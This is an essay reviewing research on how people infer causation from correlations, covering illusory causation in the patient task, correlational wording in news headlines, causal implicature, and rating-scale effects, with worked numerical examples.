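The psychologist Deanna Kuhn describes scientific reasoning as the coordination of theory and evidence, in which people interpret evidence in light of their theories and adjust the two to each other. In one of her studies, which Seifert and colleagues summarize, adults saw in school data that students did better in schools with teacher assistants, and concluded that the assistants caused the higher achievement. Kuhn suggests that people reach such conclusions partly by using background knowledge to supply a mechanism, such as extra help for struggling students, and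 judging how plausible it is. She and a colleague observed that people tend to treat evidence as an illustration of their theory and seldom ask whether the evidence contradicts it.

Seifert and colleagues think people misread correlations because they assume that a causal claim that fits the data is the only one that does. They call this a failure to examine the uniqueness of a causal theory. For example, the claim that assistants raise achievement fits the data, but the data fit equally well with the possibility that well-funded schools both hire more assistants and get better results. Checking the first claim against the data wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the claim does fit. Their explanation therefore differs from the view that prior beliefs and plausible mechanisms supply the cause, on which people misread correlations because they pay too little attention to the evidence.

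The distinction affects how the mistake can be corrected. If people were misjudging how well the evidence fits their theory, looking at more schools could help. But if funding explains the association, more schools will show the same association and the believer will grow more certain. He needs another theory, which the data do not contain. Seifert and colleagues' students fit this description. Once a worksheet had raised the possibility, most of those who accepted the algebra claim also accepted that being smart could lead to both algebra and a good job.

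Reasoning forward from cause to effect may help explain why people don't think of alternative causes on their own. In *Causal Asymmetry in Inductive Judgments*, people overlooked other causes only when reasoning in that direction. *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning* reports the same pattern in one study of medical professionals and two of undergraduates. A headline that links teacher assistants to achievement may lead readers to start with the assistants and imagine what they do. If they started with the high achievement and asked what could have produced it, they might think of funding. This is an extrapolation, because participants in these studies estimated probabilities rather than interpreting correlations.

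Seifert and colleagues cite research in which people thought more critically about information that conflicted with their beliefs, so a reader has little reason to look for a second explanation when the first one fits their beliefs.

People also tend to treat whatever stands out as the cause. *Illusory causation* (2002) reports four studies in which people watched an interaction and judged how much each person had influenced it. Their visual point of view affected what they perceived in the interaction from the start, which in turn affected their judgments of influence. Similarly, in the films of colliding balls that Ichien and Cheng discuss, viewers named a different ball as the cause depending on how the camera moved. A report of a correlational study usually names the candidate cause in the headline and may not mention a common cause at all. Readers may credit the candidate for that reason,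 although the four studies involved watching people, not reading.

### When beliefs change the evidence

A belief can also affect what evidence a person sees. Ion Yarritu and Helena Matute tested this in *Previous knowledge can induce an illusion of causality through actively biasing behavior*, using the familiar task with a useless drug. Each of the 51 participants read one of two sentences about earlier patients, then decided which of 100 patients to treat. With or without the drug, 80% of patients recovered.

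| What participants had read | Average share of patients they treated | Average rating of the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 treated patients recovered | 74% | 65 |
| 8 of 10 untreated patients recovered | 45% | 45 |

The two groups' ratings differed by 20 points, but the difference almost disappeared when Yarritu and Matute controlled for how often each person used the drug. People who expected the drug to work used it more, whether to cure patients or to test their expectation, and so saw more patients recover after taking it.

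In a second experiment, 114 people read the same sentences but could not choose whom to treat. Half watched a series in which 80% of patients took the drug, and the others watched one in which 50% did. Ratings were higher in the 80% series, and the sentences made no detectable difference.

This seems to conflict with Fugelsang and Thompson's finding that plausibility affects judgments directly. But a sentence about ten patients creates a weak expectation, which 100 further patients could easily outweigh, whereas Fugelsang and Thompson relied on beliefs that people already held. The second experiment also had fewer than 35 people in each group, so it could have missed a small effect. Expectations probably affect judgments both directly and by changing people's behavior, and the changes in behavior matter most when people can choose what to do.

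The economist Ran Spiegler, whom Ambuehl and colleagues credit with introducing causal diagrams to economics, has an example in which a false causal belief and the behavior it leads to sustain each other. He calls it the Dieter's Dilemma. A man is worried about an illness that goes with a high level of some chemical in the blood. The chemical is only a symptom. Dieting keeps its level normal but has no effect on the illness:

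diet → chemical ← illness

The man takes the symptom for the cause of the illness, so his own model is

diet → chemical → illness

Suppose half of all people are ill, half are dieting, and illness and dieting are unrelated. The chemical is high only in people who are ill and not dieting.

| Of 100 people | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Dieting | 25, chemical normal | 25, chemical normal |
| Not dieting | 25, chemical high | 25, chemical normal |

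All 25 people with a high level are ill, compared with 25 of the 75 with a normal level. The man correctly observes this association and takes it for the effect of the chemical. Since dieting guarantees a normal level, he expects a one in three chance of illness if he diets. Without dieting, his level has an even chance of being high, so he calculates

P(ill) = ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓ = ⅔

He concludes that dieting halves his risk, from 67% to 33%, when in fact the risk is 50% either way.

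The dilemma arises because dieting changes the association that the man learns from. If almost nobody diets, nearly everyone with a normal level is healthy, and dieting seems to reduce the risk by 50 percentage points. If almost everyone diets, half of the people with a normal level are ill, and the apparent benefit falls to 25 points. Suppose the man learns only from his own past and finds dieting worthwhile only if it seems to reduce his risk by at least 30 points. He will then start dieting after a long period without it and stop after a long period of dieting.

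He could find his mistake by comparing dieters with everyone else, since half of each group is ill. The example assumes he never makes this comparison and instead works out the effect of dieting only through the chemical. Bes and colleagues' students did something similar when a causal explanation changed their estimate of a probability they could have worked out from the statistics. Even so, Ambuehl and colleagues note that economic work on people who reason from mistaken causal models has remained largely theoretical.

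### Whether relying on prior belief is a mistake

A correlation is the same in both directions, so a reader often has only prior belief to help decide which variable causes the other. Suppose someone starts with the probabilities in the second column below, then learns that self-esteem and grades are correlated. Any of the three causal explanations would certainly have produced the correlation, while chance had a 5% probability of producing it.

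| Explanation | Before | After, if the reader considers all four | After, if the reader considers only the first and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-esteem improves grades | 40% | 56% | 96% |
| Good grades raise self-esteem | 10% | 14% | – |
| A common cause affects both | 20% | 28% | – |
| Chance | 30% | 2% | 4% |

If the reader considers all four explanations, self-esteem is still four times as likely to be the cause as the effect, just as it was before the survey, and surveying more students would not change that. But the probability that self-esteem improves grades has risen from 40% to 56%, because the correlation has almost ruled out chance. A person who feels that the correlation supports his theory is therefore partly right.

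The last column shows how large an error the failure of uniqueness can cause. This reader has the same relative confidence in the first and last explanations and updates correctly on the evidence, but he ends up almost certain because he has not thought of the other two. Overlooking them misled him much more than his prior belief in the theory did.

Scientists who cannot run an experiment also rely on background knowledge. Seifert and colleagues note, using smoking as their example, that these scientists sometimes accept a causal claim partly because no plausible alternative is left. A mechanism that merely sounds right is much weaker support, since people can often think of one for either causal direction. For example, confidence might help a student work harder and get better grades, but good grades might also make a student more confident.

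Even choosing which numbers to compare depends on causal beliefs. Someone studying ice cream and crime should hold the weather constant, since it is a common cause, but someone studying anxiety and weight should not hold blood pressure constant, since it is a common effect. The numbers in the two problems could be identical, so a person needs causal beliefs to decide whether to hold the third event constant. Waldmann and Hagmayer (2001) found in three experiments that people's assumptions about the causal role of a third event changed how they assessed the same data. They also found that people's use of the statistics depended on how much effort the task required, so the right beliefs are not always enough.

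## The view that correlational wording communicates a causal claim

Most people learn about an association from a sentence such as "coffee drinking is linked to longer life," without seeing the data behind it. They can still ask why the writer thought the link worth mentioning, and some linguists and psychologists think that readers often reach the causal conclusion by answering that question. On this view, a reader who takes the sentence to mean that coffee prolongs life may have understood what the writer meant.

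The philosopher Paul Grice used the word implicature for something a speaker conveys without literally stating it. Suppose a man asks a colleague whether she is coming to lunch, and she replies that she has a deadline at two. He understands that she isn't coming, because he assumes her reply is relevant to his question. She could cancel the implicature without contradicting herself by adding that she will come anyway. A causal implicature is a causal claim that listeners take from a statement whose literal meaning is only that two things are associated.

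*The rationality of inferring causation from correlational language* (Lassiter and Franke, 2024) draws on a theory that people understand every statement as the answer to some question, which they work out if nobody has asked it. In one of the paper's examples, a customer asks whether she can get one brand of rum for $8, and the clerk replies that she can get another brand at that price. She understands that the answer to her question is no, and that the clerk then answered the question she would have asked next.

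The main example is a sign on elevator doors at the University of Edinburgh that urges people to take the stairs and adds that active adults have greater cognitive function. The claim about active adults is only a correlation. People with sharper minds might choose to be more active, or good health might explain both. But someone who has just read "Take the stairs" will want to know why, and the correlation is a good reason only if activity improves the mind. Readers therefore easily infer the intended causal claim, and the writer conveys both the claim and its evidence in one short statement.

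### Statements about invented things

People already have beliefs about exercise and the mind, so we cannot tell from the sign how much of the causal message comes from its wording. Gershman and Ullman avoided this problem by using invented names such as Themaglin and Pneuben. In their first study, about 100 people read three statements like "Themaglin is associated with Pneuben." After each one, they chose whether it was more likely that Themaglin causes Pneuben or that Pneuben causes Themaglin. They knew nothing about either thing, so without a causal message in the wording, their answers should have split evenly. People chose the second thing as the cause of the first in 77% of their answers. The figure was 62% among about 100 other people who saw letters such as X and Y instead of names.

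In the second study, about 200 new participants each read five statements. Four of the statements mentioned a higher or lower risk or probability, as in "Ceflar is associated with a lower risk of Agoriv." For these four, participants had the opposite preference.

| "X is associated with a … Y" | Chose X as the cause (invented names) | Chose X as the cause (letters) |
|---|---|---|
| higher risk of | 87% | 84% |
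| lower risk of | 94% | 87% |
| higher probability of | 88% | 86% |
| lower probability of | 89% | 82% |

The answer options may account for part of these very high figures. After reading that X is associated with a higher risk of Y, people chose between "X causes an increase in Y" and "Y causes an increase in X." Only the first option matches the statement in having Y increase, so someone could pick it just because of that resemblance.

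The fifth statement was a plain association, like those in the first study, but this time the answers did not differ reliably from an even split, so Gershman and Ullman failed to replicate their own result. They suspect that the statements about risk and probability sounded more causal and made people examine the plain one more carefully.

People in both studies had no option to answer that they couldn't tell. Gershman and Ullman left this option out deliberately, because many people have memorized the slogan "correlation does not imply causation" and might just repeat it. They argue that people who saw no causal claim in the wording would choose at random. But a strong preference for one direction doesn't show a strong belief in a causal link. A person who gives X a 2% chance of causing Y, and Y a 1% chance of causing X, has good reason to choose X as the cause every time.

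The third study, with 100 people, added the option that a third factor is causally related to both X and Y, which are not directly related to each other. People still strongly preferred X as the cause for the statements about risk and probability. For plain association, 53% chose the third factor and 47% chose a causal direction, and more of that 47% chose X as the cause than Y. Between X and Y, people who read about plain association therefore favored Y as the cause in the first study, neither in the second, and X in the third.

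The 47% doesn't measure how often people misread an association, because all three answer options were causal claims. Two of them were causal directions, and people answering at random would have chosen one of those 67% of the time. An association doesn't establish the third-factor option either. Participants who thought the statement left all three possibilities open had no way to say so.

Gershman and Ullman concede that their results have two other possible explanations. One is that participants were thinking about probabilities rather than causes. Suppose that 10 of 100 people have X, 40 have Y and 8 have both. Learning that someone has X raises the probability of Y from 40% to 80%, but learning that someone has Y raises the probability of X only from 10% to 20%. A participant who imagined a lopsided relationship like this might have chosen X as the cause only because it seemed the better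 predictor.

Alternatively, people may have understood "X is associated with an increased risk of Y" as "doing X is associated with an increased risk of Y," which sounds like an intervention. Gershman and Ullman regard this as arguably another form of causal implicature, since the listener would still be inferring what the speaker meant.

### Word order and the implied question

Lassiter and Franke repeated the plain association test with 203 people, each of whom judged only one statement. B was chosen as the cause by 68% of people who saw "A is associated with B," but by only 30% of those who saw "A and B are associated." The first result agrees with Gershman and Ullman's first study and supports their suspicion that the other statements had affected answers in their second.

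The two sentences have the same literal meaning, so something about their form must have produced the difference. Lassiter and Franke explain the difference by arguing that the subject of an English sentence is usually its topic. "A is associated with B" therefore seems to be about A, and people who read it as answering the question of what causes A will take B to be the cause. In "A and B are associated," neither thing is more the topic than the other, so Lassiter and Franke expected the preference to shrink or disappear, but it reversed. They suggest that people who join two words with "and" tend to put causes before effects, as in the phrase "cause and effect," and that listeners know this.

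Word order may have had some influence in the restaurant study too, since the vignettes named self-esteem before academic performance and participants preferred self-esteem as the cause.

A direct test did not support the explanation. Lassiter and Franke showed 221 people either "Speaking of A, it is associated with B" or "Speaking of B, A is associated with it." If people look for the cause of whatever the sentence is about, those who read "Speaking of B" should have chosen A. But 68% of them chose B, the same share as without the extra phrase. Among those who read "Speaking of A," 54% chose B. Lassiter and Franke acknowledge that they had predicted a different result, but suggest that "speaking of" may not have marked the topic as they intended.

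Goodwin and Hawkins, in *Lexical Preferences, Causal Inference, and QUDs*, ask why people who read "A is associated with B" would assume it answers a question about what causes A rather than what A causes. They propose that speakers put causes after "associated with" more often than effects, and that listeners have learned this from experience. If so, different phrases should produce preferences of different strengths. Goodwin and Hawkins found this, although no phrase reversed the preference. On their account, a listener can get a causal direction from the words alone, without working out what the speaker was trying to do.

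Even a little knowledge about the variables can outweigh word order. In another of Lassiter and Franke's experiments, 413 people were told that one of the two variables, A or B, was a drug or a disease.

| Statement | Chose A as the cause | Chose B as the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The drug A is associated with B | 88% | 12% |
| A is associated with the drug B | 11% | 89% |
| The disease A is associated with B | 17% | 83% |
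| A is associated with the disease B | 48% | 52% |

Nearly everyone took the drug to be the cause, wherever it stood in the sentence. Lassiter and Franke point out that taking a drug has causes as well as effects, but the cause is usually just someone's decision to take it, which is hardly worth reporting. The causes and effects of a disease are both interesting, so word order still mattered for diseases. They accept that people might instead have learned that speakers usually talk about what drugs do. Either way, readers of real headlines nearly always know what both things are, so word order probably affects them less than it affected people reading about Themaglin.

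### Whether the wording changes decisions

Lassiter and Franke noticed that a preference for one causal direction need not involve much belief in a causal link. They therefore tested whether an association could change a decision. Participants imagined a colony in space that depends on a plant called xeliherb, and decided whether to grow xeliherb alone or together with another plant, ralocrop. Each participant read one of four reports from a science team:

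- **Intervention:** the team got a high yield of xeliherb whenever it grew ralocrop as well.
- **Association:** a high yield of xeliherb is associated with the presence of ralocrop.
- **Common cause:** the same association, plus the information that ralocrop grows only on particularly fertile ground.
- **Denial:** the same association, plus a statement that there is no evidence that growing ralocrop improves the yield.

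About 200 people took part in each of two versions, or roughly 50 for each report. The second version also mentioned that growing another plant could have a cost. The table gives the probability that the report named first led people to grow both plants more often than the second did, according to Lassiter and Franke's statistical model. They call a difference credible when its 95% interval excludes zero.

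| Reports compared | No cost mentioned | Cost mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention over denial | Nearly 100%, credible | 99%, credible |
| Association over denial | 96%, not credible | 99%, credible |
| Common cause over denial | 87%, not credible | 98%, credible |
| Association over common cause | 78%, not credible | 68%, not credible |
| Intervention over association | 77%, not credible | 52%, not credible |

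Lassiter and Franke conclude that an association can influence decisions about as much as a description of an intervention, but the experiment was too small to establish this. Even in the second version, where the two reports had nearly the same result, the interval is wide enough that the odds of growing both plants could be about two and a half times as high after either report as after the other. The clearest finding is that people were less likely to grow ralocrop when the team denied having evidence of an effect, at least when growing it might cost something.

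That could mean that the association raised people's belief in a causal link or that the denial lowered it. Every group that read about ralocrop also read about the association, and Lassiter and Franke acknowledge that merely mentioning the plant might have made people think it was useful. Growing both plants may also be a sensible gamble even for someone who doubts that ralocrop helps, just as avoiding a berry can make sense for someone who thinks it is probably harmless.

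### How readers rank causal words

Guides to science writing rank "might cause" as a stronger causal claim than "is associated with," much as Sumner and colleagues did for press releases. *How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines* (Adams, Sumner and colleagues, 2017) tested whether readers rank such phrases the same way. In four experiments, people rated or ranked headlines by how far one thing caused the other. They distinguished only three groups of phrases. Direct statements such as "makes" and "increases" ranked highest, followed by statements with "can," such as "can increase." The lowest group included "might cause," "linked" and "associated with," which readers did not consistently tell apart.

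In one experiment described in *How much are readers misled by headlines that imply correlational findings are* (Fradera, 2017), 71 people with an average age of 27 rated headlines such as "Being breast fed makes children behave better" on a scale from 0 to 100. Direct causal headlines scored 75 or more, while headlines with "linked to" and "associated with" both scored around 50. Neither the subject (science, politics or sport) nor the raters' level of science education made a difference. In later experiments, headlines with "may," "might" and "could" scored no higher than plain correlational ones, and sometimes lower.

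A score of 50 suggests that readers took "associated with" as a moderate causal claim. But 50 is also the middle of the scale, which readers might choose when they can't tell whether there is a cause. If they do, "might cause" and "is associated with" should get similar scores, because both leave the question open. Readers may have scored "can" lower because they were rating the size of the effect and not how sure they were of it. Stephan and Waldmann found in *On causal claims, contingencies, and inference* that "C causes E" implies a stronger link than "C can cause E."

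Researchers disagree about whether "associate" implies causation. Haber, Wieten and colleagues (2022), in *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research*, asked reviewers with graduate training, most of them in epidemiology, to rate the words that connect causes and outcomes in medical articles. Of 47 reviewers, 26 thought that "associate" alone carried at least some causal implication. When reviewers rated actual sentences containing the word, they found some causal implication in 79% of the sentences. Stovitz, Shrier and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating research findings*, report that many readers see no major difference in causal meaning between "predicts," "increased with" and "affects," although psychologists use "predicts" for associations that may or may not be causal. Readers' judgments were also associated with what they already believed about the topic.

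Hill, Perrett and colleagues (2024), in *Causal language and statistics instruction*, compared the influence of wording with that of topic. They surveyed 661 students in an introductory statistics course at the beginning of a semester and 473 at the end. Each student read about four invented findings and rated, from 0 to 100, how confident they were that one thing had made the other happen. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of six wordings. For a finding about vaping, some students read that it "caused" an increase in anxiety among college students, and some that it "was associated with" higher levels of anxiety. Others read that students who vaped were more anxious, but that skeptics argued anxious students may be more likely to take up vaping.

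The word "caused" raised confidence by only about seven points compared with the skeptics' version. "Associated with an increased level" raised it reliably in the first survey but not the second, and "associated with higher levels" did not raise it reliably in either. The largest difference between topics was nearly 40 points.

These results count against the view that the causal message comes mainly from the wording. Because a speaker can cancel an implicature, stating a rival explanation should have removed most of the message. But students who read the skeptics' argument still gave average ratings of 54 and 59 in the two surveys. They probably relied on what they already thought about vaping, tutoring or studying abroad, as the view based on prior beliefs would predict. They may also have rated how likely the effect was in general, instead of how well the findings supported it, as the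 question asked.

### Whether readers assume causes by default

The elevator sign places a piece of advice next to a fact without using a word like "associated," and the reader connects them. In 2005, the linguist Ted Sanders proposed that experienced readers start by assuming that two consecutive sentences are causally related, because that gives them the most informative understanding of the text. Under this causality-by-default hypothesis, someone who reads "I was very tired last night. I went to sleep earlier than usual" will infer that the tiredness caused the earlier bedtime.

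Torabi Asr and Demberg's *Implicitness of Discourse Relations* reviews experiments on both sides. In a 1997 study by Murray, people wrote a continuation for a sentence that ended with a period, and most supplied a cause or a consequence. In 2011, Kuperberg and colleagues measured brain activity and found that people processed three short sentences more easily when the sentences were causally related. But in a 1995 study, Millis and colleagues gave readers pairs of sentences without an obvious causal relation, joined by a period, "and," "after" or "because," and then asked them a "why" question. Only the readers who had seen "because" had reliably made a causal inference.

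Torabi Asr and Demberg add evidence from a large collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles in which annotators had labeled how neighboring statements were related. If readers expect causes, writers should often be able to leave out words like "because." They did so for 65% of causal relations and 46% of relations overall, but they left out the connecting word even more often when one statement restated another. Cause was the most common relation between statements with no connecting word, but it accounted for only about a quarter of these cases, so a reader who always assumed a cause would usually be wrong.

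The habit of assuming a cause may also depend on the language. Blumenthal-Dramé (2021) timed English and German speakers as they read statements with and without connecting words. If readers assume a cause anyway, a word like "because" should save them little time. She found this in English, but in German causal connecting words did help. Marchal (2025), in *Searching for signals*, found no difference between the two languages in two experiments. In the first, connecting words had no effect, possibly because of problems with the method. In the second, a connecting word sped up reading when the second statement went against expectations, as after "although," but not when it described a result. This supports the hypothesis that readers assume a cause anyway, in both languages.

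Even readers who infer a cause may not commit to it. In *No cost for canceling causal inferences in the comprehension of short English*, Duff, Anand and Rysling (2023) gave 128 people stories about choices, such as one in which Sally votes for a mayor. People read more slowly when she voted for the candidate "that has a large mustache" than when she voted for the one "that has a progressive platform," which suggests that they were already looking for her reason. When the story then said that she chose him because his name came first on the ballot, readers who had seen the progressive platform showed no sign of having to revise an earlier inference. Duff and colleagues suggest that readers make such inferences early but tentatively.

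These experiments measure how people follow a story, which they can do without believing that its events would be good evidence. The results make it plausible that a causal reading of "active adults have greater cognitive function" comes to mind quickly, but they don't show whether readers then accept that reading.

### Whether the inference is rational

Lassiter and Franke argue that inferring a cause from correlational language can be rational. *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals* (2021) presents a formal model of how such an inference could work for statements of the form "if A, then C." The listener reasons backward from the words to what the speaker probably believes, and from those beliefs to the causal relation that probably produced them. The speaker's decision to use the statement favors a causal connection, even though its literal meaning would not.

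An example with made-up numbers shows what this depends on. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that X causes Y and that a common cause explains both. A health adviser who knows the truth mentions the association 60% of the time if X causes Y, but only 10% of the time if it does not, because then it would be no use to anyone. When the listener hears her mention it, he should conclude that

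P(X causes Y | she mentions it) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.86

Now suppose the speaker is a researcher who reports every correlation in her survey without knowing what produced it. She is equally likely to mention the association whether or not it is causal, so the probability that it is causal stays at 50%. The listener hears the same sentence from both speakers, but only the adviser's choice to say it gave information about causes.

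Inferring a causal claim from correlational wording is sound when the writer knows the causal facts and means to convey them. Cautious researchers meet neither condition. They write "associated" because their study could not identify the cause, and a reader who knows this should not infer a causal claim. When a teacher says that some of her students passed, people infer that not all of them did, since she would otherwise have said so. By the same reasoning, a researcher who writes "associated" when she could have written "causes" implies that she is not in a position to claim a cause.

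Grosz and colleagues argue that researchers who write "associated" often have a cause in mind. Haber, Wieten and colleagues examined 1,170 articles that did not report randomized trials, all from leading medical journals. About a third of the abstracts recommended some action, and in 44.5% of these the recommendation implied a causal effect more strongly than the sentence reporting the result. Of the 390 articles the reviewers read in full, 80% discussed how the exposure might be causally related to the outcome, while only about a quarter warned about causal conclusions. The reviewers suggest that many researchers no longer fully believe that "association" just means association.

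Readers who see a causal claim in such an article may thus be right about what its authors think, but they would be mistaken to treat that opinion as evidence, because it may go beyond what the study could show. Readers of the elevator sign likewise understand correctly that exercise is supposed to improve the mind, but whether they should believe it depends on how much the writer knew. Lassiter and Franke's participants were in a better position, since a science team advising a colony on what to plant could be expected to mention only what mattered for the decision. Lassiter and Franke describe the causal inferences as "possibly rationalizable," and accept that they cannot rule out a cognitive bias.

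This view does little to explain illusions that people form from raw cases. In the patient task, the drug is not associated with recovery, and nobody says that it is. By asking how effective the drug is, the experimenter may suggest that it has some effect, which could raise all the ratings a little. But the question is the same however many patients recover, so it cannot explain why people rate a useless drug more highly when recovery is common.

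## Whether seeing a cause where there is no association is a mistake

Researchers who call people's ratings in the patient task illusions assume, as Matute and colleagues do, that the correct rating is zero when there is no association. But a participant who rates a useless drug at 50 may not have concluded that it works. The scale may have pushed the rating up, or the participant may have reasoned sensibly from an assumption that the experimenters did not share.

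### How the rating scale affects the illusion

In *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon*, David Ng, Jessica Lee and Peter Lovibond give three reasons why the usual scale from 0 to 100 inflates the average rating. People who think the drug makes patients worse cannot say so. Those who think it does nothing must choose 0, and respondents tend to avoid the ends of a scale. People who answer at random average 50, whereas they would average zero on a scale from −100 to 100.

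To compare the two scales, Ng and colleagues invented a machine that has a light and gives a man electric shocks. They avoided medicine because people expect it to work. Participants watched 32 occasions on which the light was on or off, and shocks were equally common either way. They rated the light's effect on one of the two scales, then estimated how many shocks the man would get in 100 observations with the light on and in 100 with it off. The first experiment had 119 participants and the second had 239.

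| | Average rating, 0 to 100 | Average rating, −100 to 100 | Estimated shocks, light on | Estimated shocks, light off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light and shocks each present 75% of the time | 57 | 39 | 72 | 45 |
| Light and shocks each present 50% of the time | 43 | 17 | 53 | 47 |

The two-sided scale reduced the illusion by about a third in the first experiment and by more than half in the second, but the average stayed reliably above zero. The lack of negative ratings on the one-sided scale probably explains only part of the difference. If the two-sided ratings in the second experiment followed a bell curve, replacing every negative one with zero would raise their average from 17 to about 25, well below the one-sided average of 43.

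The second experiment also tests Buehner and colleagues' proposal that people reason correctly from misperceived frequencies. On average, participants estimated both shock rates almost correctly. Those who reported a larger difference between the two rates gave higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.47 on the two-sided scale. But if that trend holds, a participant who reported no difference would still be expected to give a rating of about 14, so misperceived frequencies would account for only about 3 of the 17 points. By the same calculation, they would account for about half of the 39 points in the first experiment, perhaps because participants there saw the light off only eight times. Ng and colleagues conclude that people can learn both probabilities and still fail to combine them correctly.

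### What people believe before and after the evidence

Even on a two-sided scale, a single rating doesn't show how sure people are. Lee, Chow and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Distributions of Causal Beliefs in the Illusory Causation Task*, gave each participant 20 balls to divide among five possibilities, from "strongly prevents" through "no effect" to "strongly causes." Suppose someone puts 11 balls on no effect, 5 on weakly causes, 2 on strongly causes and 2 on weakly prevents. If a weak effect counts as 50 and a strong one as 100, this person's average is 17.5, about the same as the average two-sided rating in the second experiment with the light, even though this person thinks "no effect" is the most likely answer.

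In the first of two experiments, 101 people learned about a chemical that might make cells grow. They saw 48 tissue samples, half of them treated. Half of the treated samples and half of the untreated ones grew, so there was no association between the chemical and growth. Participants showed what they believed by dividing a set of balls among possible effects of the chemical. Of the 101 people, 58 did this both before and after seeing the samples. Beforehand, they put most of their balls on the two options in which the chemical causes growth. Afterward, they put more on "no effect" than on any other option, and the rest were no longer weighted toward causing or preventing growth. The other 43 people divided their balls only after seeing the samples. They also put the most on "no effect," but they still leaned toward a causal effect, and their ordinary ratings were reliably above zero.

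Lee and colleagues suggest that considering all the possibilities beforehand protected people from the illusion. If so, it did not protect the 99 people in the second experiment, who judged a drug instead of a chemical. Both groups ended with ratings reliably above zero, although "no effect" was again the most popular option.

A slight remaining tendency to see an effect can be reasonable. Someone who starts out expecting an effect and then sees 48 cases that show none should lower his expectation, but he need not abandon it. The expectation may be sensible, because scientists usually test chemicals they have some reason to think will work. Participants may have taken the experimenter's choice of topic as a hint, as the conversational view would predict.

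However, people who leaned more strongly toward a cause at the start did not reliably lean more strongly at the end. The correlation between the two was at most 0.24, though with about 50 people in each comparison, the experiments could have missed a weak relationship. A lean left over from earlier expectations should also fade as people see more evidence, but it did not fade when students in Barberia and colleagues' study saw 288 patients instead of 48.

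### Failing to notice and being ready to say yes

Someone who wrongly reports a causal link may be unable to tell that it is absent, or may need little evidence to report one. Researchers can use signal detection theory to measure these separately, as discriminability and bias, but they need cases with a real link as well as cases without one.

Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe (2024), in *When is a causal illusion an illusion?*, asked 371 students to click on a yellow circle. After one to three seconds, the students gained 10 points, lost 10 points or saw no change. Half of the time, this result came only when the student clicked again, and the rest of the time it came whether or not the student clicked. The student then chose a purple circle for "I did it" or an orange one for "I didn't do it," and learned whether the choice was correct.

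The researchers calculated discriminability (log d) and bias (log b) from the ratios of the answers:

log d = ½ log [ (correct ÷ wrong after caused events) × (correct ÷ wrong after uncaused events) ]

log b = ½ log [ ("I did it" ÷ "I didn't" after caused events) × ("I did it" ÷ "I didn't" after uncaused events) ]

Two invented students show the difference. Each sees 100 events that she caused and 100 that she did not.

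| | "I did it," caused events | "I did it," uncaused events | log d | log b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 70 | 30 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Beth | 95 | 30 | 0.82 | 0.46 |

Anna and Beth each wrongly claim 30 events. Anna does so because she has trouble telling the events apart, and she also misses 30 that she should have claimed. Beth tells them apart much better but leans toward claiming them.

By the second half of the session, the real students were right about 80% of the time. They were biased toward answering "I did it," especially after gaining points, and the students who discriminated best had the strongest bias. Gomes-Ng and colleagues conclude that some causal illusions may reflect a readiness to report causes instead of a failure to detect their absence.

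Part of this bias may have been good reasoning about timing, however. Students clicked about twice a second, so some uncaused events must have come just after a click. Suppose a student cannot tell an event her click caused from one that happens to follow it within a fifth of a second. About 40% of the uncaused events would then look caused. If she claims every event that looks caused, she will be right about all the caused events and 60% of the others, or 80% overall. She will seem biased, even though "I did it" is more likely to be right than wrong whenever she says it. But students also claimed gains more readily than losses. Timing cannot explain that difference, because gains and losses followed the same schedule, so it is better evidence of a real bias.

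These students also judged single events, half of which they had caused, whereas people in the patient task judge a whole series in which the drug does nothing. An earlier experiment that Gomes-Ng and colleagues describe is closer to the patient task. People judged whether a chemical helped bacteria survive. They were more willing to report an effect when survival was more common, but they were no worse at telling effective chemicals from ineffective ones. On this evidence, high outcome density lowers the amount of evidence people require before they report a cause, but does not stop them from learning about the contingency.

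In related experiments, people also reported more causal relations when they earned more points for correctly saying that a relation existed than for correctly saying that it didn't. Reporting more relations in that case is a sensible way to act, like avoiding a suspicious berry, but it does not justify giving a useless drug a high rating.

### Hidden causes among the untreated patients

Participants in the patient task are not told why some untreated patients recover. Lovibond, Chow and Lee (2023), in *How do Participants Interpret Trials from Individual Cells in a Causal Illusion Task?*, asked them what they thought the reason was. In the first of two experiments, 148 people saw 64 patients, three quarters of whom took an invented drug. The recovery rate was 75% with or without the drug. Participants rated how far the drug had prevented or caused recovery "relative to no treatment," on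 a scale from −100 to 100. The ratings averaged 24 in one group and 30 in another, so the illusion persists even when people are explicitly asked to compare the drug with no treatment.

To explain why untreated patients recovered, 62 people mentioned strong immune systems, 32 a milder illness and 20 spontaneous recovery. But when they explained why treated patients recovered, 85 of the 148 mentioned only the drug. In the second experiment, 183 people chose their explanations from a list. All but two gave one of the following reasons why treated patients recovered.

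| Why treated patients recovered | People | Average rating when 75% took the drug | Average rating when 50% took the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the drug | 41 | 52 | 40 |
| Partly the drug, partly whatever helped the untreated patients | 96 | 37 | 30 |
| Mostly whatever helped the untreated patients | 44 | 13 | 0 |

Lovibond, Chow and Lee reported three experiments of this kind in *Illusory or normative?* (2025). Participants rated the hidden causes, such as strong immunity, as less likely in patients who recovered with treatment than in those who recovered without it.

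This assumption can reconcile an effective drug with equal recovery rates. Suppose that 75 of 100 untreated patients recover because their immune systems are strong enough, but that only 50 of 100 treated patients have immune systems as strong. If 75 treated patients recover all the same, the drug must have cured 25 of the 50 who would otherwise have stayed ill. When ΔP is zero but the background causes differ between untreated patients (b₀) and treated ones (b₁), the drug's causal power is

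w = (b₀ − b₁) / (1 − b₁) = (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5

The drug helps a great deal here, but ΔP is zero because the treated patients were worse off to begin with. Doctors tend to treat sicker people, as in the aspirin example. The instructions in the patient task usually don't say how anyone came to take the drug, so Lovibond and colleagues argue that zero is the correct rating only if whatever helped the untreated patients also acted on the treated ones. They conclude that the task is too ambiguous to prove that participants who gave high ratings reasoned poorly, though they don't claim that these participants reasoned well.

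Independent evidence suggests that assumptions about untreated cases matter. *Base-rate expectations modulate the causal illusion* reports two experiments in which changing how often people expected the outcome to occur changed their illusions in a way compatible with rational use of the four cells.

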